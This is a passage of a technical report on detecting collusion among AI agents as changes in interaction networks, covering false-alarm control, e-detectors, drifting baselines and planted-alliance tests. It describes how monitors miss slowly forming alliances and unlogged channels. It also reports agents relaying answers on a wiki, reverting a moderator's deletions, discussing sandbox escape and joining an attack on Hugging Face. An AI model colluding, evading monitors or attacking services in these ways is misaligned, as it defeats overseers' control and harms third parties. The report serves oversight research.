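Limiting the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period is a much stronger guarantee than setting an average run length. False alarms usually arrive at random, so an average run length of 1,000 days still leaves a 63 per cent chance of one within the first 1,000 days. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that the evidence needed to keep this probability below *α* over *T* snapshots grows with ln *T* + ln(1/*α*). A 5 per cent limit over 1,000 days therefore requires about 9.9 nats of evidence, compared with 6.9 for an average run length of 1,000 days.

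Yu and colleagues simulated networks over 300 snapshots, with a change after the 150th, and ran 100 trials of each setting. These results are for networks of 150 nodes. For the first guarantee, they set the threshold to give a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in 200 snapshots, and for the second, they set a run length of 200.

| What changed | Delay, 5% guarantee | Trials with a false alarm | Delay, run length 200 | Trials with a false alarm |
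|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which two of three communities had the most contact | 32.9 | 2% | 23.6 | 18% |
| All tie rates fell by about half | 22.8 | 5% | 23.5 | 6% |
| All tie rates rose slightly | 17.7 | 2% | 11.1 | 0% |
| A quarter of the nodes took new positions | 3.4 | 5% | 2.4 | 26% |

They compared this with three versions of the method in *Sequential change-point detection based on nearest neighbors* (2016), which checks whether recent networks resemble each other more than they resemble older ones. Under the 5 per cent guarantee, the best version took 10 to 146 snapshots to detect the change. The simulation stopped after 150 snapshots, so the longest of these delays mean that it rarely found the change at all. With a run length of 200, one version detected the fall in tie rates faster than the new method, in 12.8 snapshots, but gave a false alarm before the change in 41 per cent of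 trials.

The theory is less encouraging about small alliances. Its upper limit on the delay is an unspecified constant times *rnρ* ln(*γ*)/*κ*², where *r* is the number of separate patterns in the change and the other symbols mean the same as for completed records. For the alliance, the limit is 124 days times that constant. The method is suited to changes that involve much of the network.

Yu and colleagues also tried it on phone records showing which of 96 people at MIT were near each other each day. The alarms came on 27 December 2004, five days into the winter recess, and on 31 March 2005, five days into the spring recess. The nearest-neighbour method didn't signal the winter change until the end of January. Both recesses changed how active people were as well as whom they met. The threshold was lenient, since it was the highest score in the training period. The first test lasted about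 as long as its training period, so even without a change, the score would have had roughly an even chance of exceeding the threshold during the test.

### Why false alarms exceed the stated rate

A stated run length holds only if three conditions are met, and real deployments often meet none of them: the baseline must be accurate, the ties must behave as the model assumes, and the operator must count every chart.

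A short baseline gives unreliable limits. If an operator underestimates the standard deviation by 15 per cent, a typical error with 25 snapshots, limits meant to be three standard deviations wide are only 2.55 wide. The average run length between false alarms then falls from 370 snapshots to 93. Overestimating the standard deviation makes the chart slower to detect changes. Wilson and colleagues found that a split took about 34 snapshots to detect with 1,000 baseline networks, 145 to 165 with 50, and 224 to 275 with 25. They describe the method's performance as comparable across the three baselines, but these figures don't support that for splits. They also warn against promising a particular run length when the baseline is small.

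Bursty traffic is a second cause of false alarms. If successive daily counts have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day, the standard deviation of an EWMA with *λ* = 0.2 is about 1.5 times what the formula for independent counts gives. The average then falls outside its limits on one day in 20 instead of one in 370.

Pairs can also depend on each other within a day. On day 30, a single shared configuration file creates a tie in all 16 cross-team pairs at once. The CUSUM treats these ties as independent coincidences, so it rises by 29 nats, enough to pass even the 25-nat threshold for unknown members.

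The third cause is the number of things an operator watches. If each of the 1,770 pairs has its own detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 a day, the network produces 1.77 false alarms daily. To reduce the total to one in 1,000 days, each pair needs a rate of one in 1.77 million a day. Each detector then needs 14.4 nats of evidence to raise an alarm, which a single allied pair would take about 44 days to supply. Searching for whole groups is far quicker despite its penalty, because 16 pairs contribute evidence at the same time. False alarms also add up across group charts. For three teams, the method of Wilson and colleagues needs nine charts, which together would give a false alarm about every 41 days if each had a run length of 370.

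### Modelling the dependence

One remedy for bursts is to predict each snapshot from the previous ones and monitor only the errors. *Change Detection in a Dynamic Stream of Attributed Networks* (Reisi Gahrooei and Paynabar, 2017) does this with a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of the current tie rates after each snapshot and uses that estimate to predict the next one. An EWMA chart then tracks the average prediction error. Ordinary rhythms and drifts are predictable, so they cause few alarms.

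One study simulated weekly contacts among 50 students and tuned three methods so that each ran for an average of 200 snapshots before a false alarm. The filter took an average of 8.6 snapshots to detect a moderate fall in contact across the whole network. A method that pooled the last five networks took 59, and one that used only the latest network took 113. All three performed about equally well when the change was large. The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the filter uses, which favours the filter.

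Dependence between snapshots can delay detection even when the alarm threshold accounts for it. In *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks*, Li and Li (2019) derived a formula for the threshold that gives a chosen run length when nearby snapshots depend on each other. They studied networks of correlations, such as those between brain regions. For a target of about 5,000 snapshots, the simulated run lengths ranged from 4,253 to 6,794. But in one setting, the average detection delay rose from 16 snapshots with independent data to 20 when each snapshot depended on its neighbours, and to 24 when the dependence extended two snapshots away.

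### Setting the threshold by block resampling

An operator without a trustworthy model can set the threshold from the log itself:

1. Choose a baseline period with no known change.
2. Cut it into blocks of consecutive days, such as whole weeks. The blocks should be longer than a typical burst.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial record.
4. Run the complete detector on many such records, including any search over groups and all the charts.
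5. Raise the threshold until the average time to the first alarm reaches the target.

The artificial records preserve most of the dependence between days, because each block keeps its days in order, and all of the dependence between pairs, because each day keeps its whole network. Shuffling single days would destroy the bursts and make the threshold too low.

The method can't create events that the baseline lacks. The first 60 days of the running example contain only eight full weeks, too few to show what happens once in 1,000 days. The operator can find the thresholds for run lengths of 20, 50 and 100 days and extrapolate, since the threshold of a CUSUM rises roughly with the logarithm of the run length. This extrapolation assumes that rare events resemble common ones. A single shared file like the one on day 30 would also appear in many of the artificial records, so the operator has to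 decide whether to keep it as normal behaviour or correct the network first.

### E-detectors

An e-detector guarantees a minimum expected time to a false alarm without a full model of the ties. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as a nonnegative running score *M*. As long as nothing changes, the expected value of *M* at any stopping time is at most the expected number of snapshots up to then. If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches 1,000, the expected score at the alarm is at least 1,000, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 snapshots.

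One way to build such a score is

*M*ₜ = *E*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1),

where *E*ₜ is a non-negative measure of today's evidence that averages at most 1, given the past, if nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio of the CUSUM qualifies if the model is right, but so do measures that assume much less. For the 16 pairs, an operator could use

*E*ₜ = 1 + 19(*x*ₜ − 0.05),

where *x*ₜ is the share of the pairs with a tie today. This works like a bet that pays off when the share is above 5 per cent. The guarantee holds if the expected share, given everything that happened before, never exceeds 5 per cent in normal operation. The pairs can depend on each other in any way.

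Under the weaker assumption, the alliance adds about 1.65 nats a day to this score instead of 5.2, so an alarm takes about four days instead of 1.3. In return, the shared file of day 30 adds only 2.9 nats, well short of the 6.9 needed for an alarm. Bursts remain a concern because a busy day may raise the next day's expected share above 5 per cent. The operator would then have to allow for a higher normal rate, which would slow detection further.

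The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so an operator can average one for each of the 70 million candidate groups and keep the same threshold. If only the true group's score grows, averaging divides that score by 70 million, a penalty of 18 nats. The search penalty is the same as before, but the run length is now guaranteed. Groups that overlap the true one would also gain some evidence, so the actual penalty would be somewhat smaller.

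Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game's winning margin exceeds 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than 1. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with a provable run length for many problems in which the data's distribution is unknown. An operator can instead limit the probability of any false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often delays detection.

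### Baselines that absorb the change

Agents' normal behaviour drifts as operators add tasks and update models, so a fixed baseline eventually raises alarms about harmless changes. Wilson and colleagues recommend a moving baseline for networks that are likely to evolve. But as a moving baseline updates, it can also incorporate the alliance's behaviour as normal.

Suppose the tie rate of the 16 pairs rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.30 over 100 days, or by 0.0025 a day. An operator compares each day's rate with an exponential average of the earlier days that gives the newest one a weight of 0.1. The average lags the rise by about ten days, so the gap never exceeds 0.025, or 0.4 ties a day across the 16 pairs, which is well within ordinary variation. By day 100 the alliance is complete and the monitor classifies it as normal. The gap would reach 0.16 if the newest day had a weight of only 0.01,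 and 0.25 if the operator used a fixed baseline.

Detectors can also absorb a sudden change into their baseline if they miss it at first. Reisi Gahrooei and Paynabar describe a "short window of opportunity" for the method that predicts each network from the last one, because the errors shrink again once a single snapshot of the new behaviour has entered the prediction. Li and Li found a similar effect with a moving window of 100 snapshots. Once the window contains only the new behaviour, a change that hasn't yet raised an alarm probably never will. With a run length of about 5,000, their rule needs a change about a fifth as large as the original structure to raise an alarm.

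An operator can run two detectors, one with a moving baseline for sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline from a period that someone has checked. If only the fixed-baseline detector signals, the likely cause is slow drift, and the operator can look at which pairs changed before accepting the new behaviour as normal. The fixed baseline should change only when someone deliberately replaces it and records the date and reason. Because either detector can raise a false alarm, each needs a run length of about 2,000 days to give a combined run length of 1,000 days.

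## Testing whether a detector sees alliances or only activity

A detector can flag the day alliances shifted merely because activity also changed that day. Most recorded events that change who interacts with whom also change how much everyone interacts, as Christmas did in the student dormitory. *Conditional Entropy of Heat Diffusion on Temporal Networks* (2026) describes this mix of changes in activity and communities as typical of real networks. If researchers test a detector only on such events, a high score does not show that it would find an alliance that forms without any change in activity.

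Tests on AI agents can have the same weakness. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studied monitors for collusion among language models in simulated committees. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.542 when colluders were compared with agents that had been given the same instruction to collude but refused. The classifier had mostly picked up ways in which both colluders and refusers differed from ordinary agents.

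### A baseline of two counts

Ali measured how far this problem affects published change detectors. The study compares thirteen of them with a baseline that uses only two numbers from each snapshot: how many vertices are active (have at least one tie) and how many ties there are. For each number, the baseline subtracts the mean of the previous five snapshots from the mean of the latest two, and divides the result by the typical change from one snapshot to the next. With *V* for the active vertices and *E* for the ties, the score is

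√(Δ*V*² + ¼Δ*E*²).

The typical change is a median over the whole record. A second version computes the median from only the first 20 snapshots, as a live monitor would have to.

This score doesn't measure who is tied to whom. In the running example, all 60 agents have ties nearly every day, so only the number of ties can affect the score. The alliance adds 4 ties a day, but the means of two such windows differ by about 11 by chance alone.

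The baseline also has a statistical justification. Suppose each agent has its own usual chance of being active, and an event shifts the log-odds of all these chances by the same amount. Let *c*ᵢ be the number of the seven snapshots in which agent *i* is active, and *x*ᵢ the number of the latest two. The standard test for such a shift adds up each agent's excess in the latest two snapshots, and Ali showed that

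Σ(*x*ᵢ − 2*c*ᵢ/7) = (10/7) × (mean number active in the latest two − mean number active in the previous five).

The agents' individual rates cancel out, leaving only the change in the count. The same identity holds for pairs of agents and the number of ties.

Ali used ten datasets with 198 labelled events. The datasets include messages between students, e-mails at Enron, transfers of a cryptocurrency, contacts at a school and a conference, and correlations between body sensors. Four of them come from the papers that introduced some of the detectors. Six of the thirteen detectors, including LAD, are label-blind, meaning they give the same result if the vertices exchange names. The other seven compare the same vertices over time. The simplest of these, Hamming distance, adds up the changes in every pair's tie rate.

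The measure of success is the event percentile. For each event, Ali took a detector's highest score in a short window starting at the event, and calculated the share of event-free windows of the same length with a lower highest score, counting ties as half. If the event's score is higher than those of 74 out of 100 event-free windows, its percentile is 0.74. A detector whose score never changes always gets 0.5. Ali averaged the percentiles within each dataset and then across datasets, so that the 97 events in the body-sensor record would not dominate the average.

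### How the detectors ranked real events

| Method | All ten datasets | Events that change activity by design | Other events | Four datasets with most events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two counts | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Two counts, scaled from early data | 0.728 | 0.795 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Turnover of active vertices | 0.665 | 0.706 | 0.639 | 0.679 |
| Hamming distance | 0.664 | 0.623 | 0.708 | 0.743 |
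| Network binary segmentation | 0.656 | 0.568 | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| Adjacency spectral embedding | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.683 | 0.749 |
| LAD | 0.610 | 0.657 | 0.591 | 0.566 |

No detector ranked the events significantly better than the two counts across all ten datasets. The best, Hamming distance, scored 0.664. This is partly because, on average, 45 per cent of the labelled events were large changes in activity, compared with 15 per cent of the quiet windows. A change was large if at least one of the counts changed more than it did in 90 per cent of quiet windows.

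The counts did best on events such as holidays, meals and the ends of terms, which change activity by design. On the remaining events, three detectors scored slightly higher than the counts, but none significantly so. The counts had the highest score on only two of the ten datasets, the dormitory and the school.

On the four datasets with at least ten events, three methods that follow individual vertices outperformed the counts. These were Hamming distance, network binary segmentation and adjacency spectral embedding, which places each vertex according to the main patterns in the adjacency matrix. They outperformed the counts scaled from early data by 0.09 to 0.10, but the ordinary counts by only 0.02 to 0.03. Two of the three also respond to which vertices are active, and Ali could not separate their leads from the effect of turnover alone.

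With only ten datasets, the comparison has little statistical power. A detector would have needed a true lead of 0.12 to 0.25 for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, so the comparison could easily have missed a smaller one. Ali also added or constructed six of the datasets, and used three of the ten to choose settings for the counts and five detectors. The study did not run a fitted block model on the datasets. It is therefore good evidence that sensitivity to activity improves scores on these benchmarks, but weak evidence that the detectors cannot recognise structure.

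### Changing structure while activity stays fixed

A more direct test changes who is tied to whom without changing how active each agent is. The usual tool is the double-edge swap, which *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) traces to 1891. The swap replaces two ties, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*, so each of the four agents loses one tie and gains one. According to *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021), a long enough series of random swaps makes every network with the same number of ties for each agent equally likely, with rare exceptions.

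Other shuffles preserve different features of the network, and *Randomized reference models for temporal networks* (2018) defines each shuffle by what it preserves. *Structural Exposure and Subsequent Neighborhood Stability in Temporal Networks* (2026) warns that shuffling times, shuffling partners and rewiring ties test different things. Rewiring each snapshot suits this test because it leaves every agent's daily activity unchanged.

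Ali replaced 15 consecutive snapshots of real records with rewired copies and measured how much each detector's highest score rose over the first five. Rises were measured in standard deviations of the detector's highest scores in quiet windows. In five tests on the conference and body-sensor records, the rewiring moved 14 to 40 per cent of the ties, yet no label-blind detector's highest score rose by even 0.1 standard deviations. The changes were still large enough to measure. Degree assortativity, the tendency of busy vertices to have ties with other busy ones, rose by 0.2 to 2.0 in four of the five tests. Of two distances that compare ties pair by pair, Hamming distance rose by more than 0.2 in two tests and Jaccard distance by 0.45 in another.

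Some of this response came from lost continuity rather than the new pattern of ties. Ali rewired each snapshot separately, which broke up contacts that had persisted from one snapshot to the next. When Ali applied the same rewiring to all 15 snapshots of the conference record, the responses of Hamming distance, Jaccard distance and network binary segmentation fell below 0.1. An artificial alliance should therefore keep the same members throughout, because a detector may otherwise react to the lost continuity.

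Block models allow the same kind of test with simulated networks. In one test with 1,000 vertices, the number of groups changed while the expected number of ties per vertex stayed the same. The counts had an event percentile of 0.40, no better than chance, and the label-blind detectors scored 0.39 to 0.59. Four methods that follow individual vertices scored 0.87 to 0.97. When Ali also let the number of ties change, as in the original versions of this test and another, the two counts scored 0.97 and 1.00.

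Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test of their DeepWalk method, which averages the agents' positions. Each simulated record had 100 snapshots of 150 nodes, with three communities in the first half, five in the second and the same expected number of ties throughout. They used 999 records without a change to set each detector's threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, then tested it on 200 new ones. DeepWalk detected the change in every record, spectral embedding in 62 per cent, SCPD (another label-blind method) in 15 per cent, a count of ties in 3 per cent and LAD in 2 per cent. When the change was a quarter as strong, DeepWalk's rate fell to 17 per cent. These changes regrouped the whole network, so they are much easier to detect than a change involving eight agents out of 60.

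### When agents exchange partners

No label-blind method, including LAD, can tell which agent is which. If two agents exchange all their partners, the summaries these methods compute do not change, and more data cannot help. An operator who wants to know when agents change sides therefore needs a method that tracks named agents and a log with reliable identifiers.

Ali confirmed this by pairing up half the active vertices and swapping the names within each pair. LAD and the other deterministic label-blind scores did not change, while Hamming distance rose by 0.50 standard deviations on the body-sensor record. But a score that tracks names can still fail. In a simulation where 40 pairs of vertices swapped places between equally dense groups, Hamming and Jaccard distance scored only 0.08 and 0.12 above the counts, and neither difference was significant.

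### Why tuned F1 scores mislead

Researchers often judge change detectors by their F1 score. Precision *P* is the share of alarms that match a real change, recall *R* is the share of real changes that an alarm matches, and F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) counts an alarm as correct if it falls within five time steps of a change, and credits only one alarm per change.

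F1 depends on the alarm schedule as well as on the detector. One of Ali's datasets records answers on a help site for the Ubuntu operating system. The events to detect are Ubuntu's releases, which come six months apart. A constant score reached a perfect F1 of 1.00 on this dataset. The score was above the threshold, so a new alarm came as soon as the quiet period after the last one ended. With a quiet period of the right length, the alarms coincided with the releases.

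F1 can also favour a method that never raises an alarm. Precision is undefined without alarms, so van den Burg and Williams add the start of the record to both the true and the reported changes. If there is one real change, a method that raises no alarms has a precision of 1, a recall of ½ and an F1 of 0.67. A method that finds the change but also raises three false alarms has a precision of 2/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. An operator looking for a harmful alliance would usually prefer the second method.

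Point adjustment, another common practice, credits a detector with a whole labelled interval if it raises a single alarm anywhere in that interval. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) cites earlier work in which random scores got nearly perfect results under this practice. On the body-sensor record, the two counts had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.84, above the 0.78 reported for a neural-network detector designed for such data.

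Better measures can still fail if researchers report the best of many attempts. Lyu gave random detectors repeated tries on six benchmarks and checked how often they came within 10 per cent of the best real detector's score. With one try, they did so on at most 11 per cent of the series under any of the newer measures. Under affiliation-F1, one of those measures, they did so on a quarter of the series with three tries and on 98 per cent with 41. Extra tries made little difference in most cases under measures based on precision and recall over all thresholds. In a fair comparison, researchers fix the settings in advance and state how many they tried.

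The event percentile needs no tuning, but it does not show how a detector performs at a usable threshold. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, one monitor scored 0.91 at ranking collusion above honest discussion, but caught only 45 per cent of attempts when limited to false alarms on 1 per cent of honest discussions. For deployment, it is more useful to fix the false-alarm rate first and then compare how many changes each detector finds.

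### Planting alliances in a quiet log

An operator rarely has real alliances with known dates to test on. *Monitoring dynamic networks* (2019) argues that only simulation lets an investigator be sure whether and when a change took place. The operator can get close to that certainty with real data by planting artificial alliances in a quiet part of the log.

A careless plant brings the confound back. If the operator simply adds ties between the members, they also become busier. In the running example, each allied agent has one extra tie a day, so over 30 days the eight members' combined tie count rises by about six standard deviations. A method that only looked for busy agents could find them. Jin, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Phase transition for detecting a small community in a large network*, show that tests based on tie counts can lose all their power once the busier members are compensated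 for. For a group of *N* among *n* equally active agents, with tie probability *a* inside the group and *c* outside it, every agent has the same expected number of ties if the probability between the group and the rest is

*b* = [*c*(*n* − *N*) − *aN*]/(*n* − 2*N*).

With 60 agents, no teams, a group of eight, *a* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.13, this gives *b* = 0.10. In a real log, swaps achieve the same result without a model. A full test would go as follows:

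1. Set aside a quiet stretch with no known change. Use one part to set thresholds and another for testing.
2. Plant alliances of several sizes and strengths, using swaps that keep every agent's daily number of ties. Randomising the recipients of single ties, as *Learning-Based Link Anomaly Detection in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024) does, produces isolated oddities instead of a group.
3. Check that each plant can be found. *Beat the Counter First* (2026) planted 800 ties that closed triangles in a stream of 80,000, and used a simple count of common neighbours to confirm that the pattern was recoverable. For an alliance, the check is a detector that already knows the members.
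4. Run the two counts and the turnover of active agents beside the detector, all at the same false-alarm rate.
5. Record how often the detector raises an alarm while the alliance lasts, and the delay when it does. Also compare the agents it names with the true members, which *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring* (2016) lists as a separate requirement.

### A test on the running example

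The test plants an alliance of four agents from team A and four from team B on day 61. Suppose alliance members *a* (team A) and *b* (team B) have no tie on a given day. The operator finds a non-member *x* in team B that has a tie with *a*, and another non-member *y* that has a tie with *b* but not with *x*. It then replaces the ties *a*–*x* and *b*–*y* with *a*–*b* and *x*–*y*, so teammates *b* and *x* exchange partners. In half the swaps, the two teams' roles are reversed.

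If the operator does this each day for about a quarter of the allied pairs that lack a tie, the tie probability on the 16 pairs rises from 0.05 to nearly 0.30. It does not quite reach 0.30 because some days have too few suitable ties. This takes about four swaps a day, which move only 3.5 per cent of the ties, far fewer than Ali's rewirings.

When *x* and *b* are on the same team, the swaps leave the totals within and between teams unchanged, along with the two counts. If *a* and *b* each gave up a tie with a teammate instead, the swaps would raise ties between teams A and B from 20 to 28 a day, and a chart of team totals could signal without any information about the alliance.

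Days in the example are independent, so the operator can simulate records from the fitted block model. Each record covers 90 days, and the first 30 are the baseline. The operator sets each method's threshold so that it raises an alarm between days 31 and 90 in 5 per cent of 1,000 records without an alliance. The test then uses 200 new records without an alliance and 200 for each type of planted alliance, with members chosen at random. An alarm before day 61 counts as false. The two counts should raise their first alarm after day 60 in only 2 or 3 per cent of the records with a planted alliance, so a detector with a similar rate has not responded to the alliance.

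The evidence budget for live alarms predicts roughly how long a search over all possible groups should take. A 5 per cent limit over 60 days requires 7.1 nats, plus 11.6 for the 108,300 possible alliances with two agents from each of two teams, or 18 for those with four from each. The expected delays in days are:

| Alliance | Tie probability 0.10 | Tie probability 0.20 | Tie probability 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
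| Two agents from each team | 230 | 33 | 14 |
| Four agents from each team | 76 | 11 | 5 |

A good detector should usually find three of these six alliances in the 30 days available. If it also seems to find the weakest one, the operator should suspect a flaw in how that alliance was planted, such as swaps that changed a total they were meant to preserve.

Alliances can also have other shapes. *Monitoring communication outbreaks among an unknown team of actors in dynamic networks* (2016) tests teams in which everyone communicates more, and teams in which only a leader communicates more with the rest. A detector tuned to dense groups may miss the leader-centered teams.

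Finally, the test needs harmless events that resemble alliances, for the same reason that Mohsin and Rahman included agents that refused to collude. For this deployment, the operator could add a shared configuration file that ties eight agents together for a day, a week in which every agent sends more messages, and a pair of swapped identifiers. The operator should report the false-alarm rate for each kind of event separately, because an average over mostly ordinary days would look low even if the detector raised an alarm at every shared file.

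## What has been found in records of AI agents

Records of real AI agents rarely come with the known members and dates of a planted alliance, so analysts have to check their results against whatever other evidence they have. The fullest public record so far comes from a small German wiki. In September 2026, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that thousands of OpenAI's agents had used the wiki for about six weeks to share answers to timed research questions. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves.

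### Testing the wiki log for coordination

Von Arx and colleagues released the wiki's log and described the coordination mainly by quoting the agents' posts. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, used the same log, which holds 14,591 revisions, to ask whether different agents worked on the same pages more than chance would predict. The test has four steps:

1. Find every pair of revisions to the same page within 24 hours of each other.
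2. Count the pairs in which the two revisions came from different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the revisions and count again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones. A higher count suggests that agents worked together, and a lower one that each tended to work on a page alone.

In the first attempt, two different agents had made each of the 2,286,667 pairs tested. The p-value was 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. The result was worthless because the program had discarded every pair made by a single agent before the test began. Analysts often do this when they draw a network, since a tie needs two agents. Shuffling the names then turned some of the remaining pairs into same-agent pairs, so no shuffled count could be higher than the real one. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of different-agent pairs was identical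 to the total.

The same mistake would reverse the result in the running example. On an average quiet day, 60 of the 231 ties (26 per cent) cross team lines. Assigning agents to teams at random would give 68 per cent, so the agents deal with other teams much less than chance predicts. If an analyst kept only the 60 cross-team ties before testing, all 60 would cross team lines, compared with about 41 under random assignment. The agents would then wrongly appear to have a strong preference for other teams.

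For the corrected test, Murtuza built the pairs without looking at the names. The main version left out eight very busy pages and all agents with fewer than five revisions. Different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 remaining pairs, which was significantly fewer than chance predicts. The result had the same direction for every minimum level of activity:

| Minimum revisions per agent | Pairs | Made by different agents |
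|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 92.0% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.7% |

Murtuza attributes the result to editing sessions, in which one agent saves the same page several times in a row. The share made by different agents decreases from the top of the table to the bottom because prolific agents return to their own pages more often.

Murtuza left the eight busy pages out of the pair counts because they would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and supplied 95 per cent of the total. Files with many users dominate a projection in the same way. The busiest page, probably the wiki's front page, had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. It was also one of the most important, since agents repeatedly vandalised the front page and a volunteer moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza therefore kept the busy pages in the other analyses.

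### Why the relaying was real

The content of the agents' messages shows that they coordinated, even though the corrected result might seem to show otherwise. Murtuza classed 4,320 revisions, or 31.6 per cent of those analysed, as communication between agents. Many gave a confirmed answer, a round number or the time remaining, and some directed other agents to a main relay page. Von Arx and colleagues describe at least one case in which an agent gave up some of its own performance to pass information to another that had fallen behind. Such help fits the definition of an alliance more closely than any count of shared pages does.

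The count of 4,320 is approximate because it comes from a search for words the agents used often, such as "relay" and "cohort". All 132 matches in a sample contained at least one strong term, but this doesn't show how often another agent read or used the message. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" found only 33 revisions, so an operator should read some of the log before choosing search terms.

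The pair count missed the relaying for several reasons:

- It ignores content. Two agents that exchange answers count the same as two that happen to edit one page.
- It gives long sessions great weight. An agent that saves a page ten times in a day makes 45 same-agent pairs, while a message and one reply make a single pair.
- It misses readers. An agent that reads an answer on the wiki and uses it elsewhere leaves no revision.
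- It depends on names. If one agent posts under two names, its own session looks like cooperation.

The test also had little power to detect cooperation, as Murtuza acknowledges. The main version covered 606 agents and 6,467 revisions. If all the agents had been equally active, shuffling their names would have left only about 41 same-agent pairs out of 27,162, so even perfect turn-taking could have raised the number of different-agent pairs only about 41 above chance. The test could easily detect editing sessions, because the log contained 3,110 same-agent pairs, far more than those 41.

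Shuffling names across the whole six weeks can also bias the comparison. If each agent ran for only a few hours, its revisions would be close together in time, so it would pair with itself more often than it does after shuffling, even if it chose pages at random. An analyst could reduce this bias by shuffling names only among revisions from the same day, and could also treat each editing session as one event. Murtuza recommends the quadratic assignment procedure, which preserves more of the dependence between pairs by shuffling the rows and columns of the agent-by-agent table together.

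The order of revisions is weak evidence of relaying. About 73 per cent of the communication revisions came directly after another agent's revision of the same page, compared with 62 per cent of all revisions. Busy pages may explain part of the difference, because nearly every revision there follows one by another agent.

An agent's position in the network was a poor indicator of whether it was relaying. When Murtuza grouped the agents by behaviour, the larger group communicated more, while the smaller group made more revisions and was more central, so an operator who investigated the most central agents first would have started with the frequent editors.

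The log links 62 revisions, made under 53 different agent names, to the specific moderator deletions they reversed. This shows that many agents worked towards the same end against the same person, though each could have acted alone. Pages had 0.6 fewer revisions on average in the week after a deletion than in the week before. This drop may overstate the effect of deletion, since the moderator probably deleted pages that agents had just been editing.

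Errors in joining the files also hid real behaviour. The file of deletions gave only a page's title, while the file of revisions put the wiki's name before the title, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page at first. After a correction, 3,969 did. An operator who finds no events of a given kind should check the log before concluding that none occurred.

### Channels missing from the log

A log can also lack the most important ties. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. A log of permitted messages would have shown no ties between the agents, so no community method or change detector could have found the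 alliance in it. Even the dataset that OpenAI compiled for METR lacked a small part of the communication.

The wiki log is incomplete for the same reason. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced the agents to about a dozen other websites. The agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki between May and July, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single statistics task. If a group moved from the German wiki to one of these sites, an analyst with only the wiki log would record that the alliance had ended when it was still active.

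### How lasting groups are on Moltbook

An operator can use a long time window only if groups last long enough to fill it. Moltbook provides several records of agents meeting on an open site, but none of the studies below measured how long an alliance lasted.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for agents that stayed at the centre of the site, which had more than two million registered agents. They built a separate network for each day, with a tie from every commenter to the agent it answered. They scored the agents by PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if it receives comments from other high-scoring agents. They then ranked each day's agents by score, found the largest gap between consecutive scores, and called the agents above it that day's "supernodes".

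Fewer than ten agents were supernodes each day, and the set kept changing. Li and colleagues conclude that no stable core formed. The top agents' combined PageRank score also fell sharply after the first few days. However, the scores of all agents add up to 1, so the top agents' share tends to fall whenever more agents join.

The cut-off rule may exaggerate the turnover. Suppose the top four scores are 0.050, 0.048, 0.030 and 0.029. The largest gap comes after the second agent, so there are two supernodes. If the second agent's score fell to 0.039 the next day and the others stayed the same, only the first agent would qualify, even though the second would still rank second. An analyst could measure turnover more reliably by comparing the agents' full rankings from one day to the next.

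Pooling interactions over many days can hide this turnover. Price and colleagues pooled 12 days of Moltbook and found that attention was extremely concentrated. In the 30-day record of Mukherjee and colleagues, 1 per cent of agents held 46 per cent of the positions on the shortest paths between other agents. A pooled network doesn't show whether the same agents were central every day. For example, the four accounts that flooded the site with comments in a single day would look central throughout the period.

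Contact on Moltbook also had little measurable effect on what agents wrote. Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post, taking, for example, the 20 posts on each side. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones, and random posts from the same day gave similar results. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. A community detected from comments on this site is therefore weak evidence of an alliance.

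*Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days, describes governments, tribal identities and organised religions that appeared in the agents' posts within three to five days, but only 4.1 per cent of the interactions were reciprocated. An analyst who grouped agents by what they wrote could find tribes whose members rarely answered one another.

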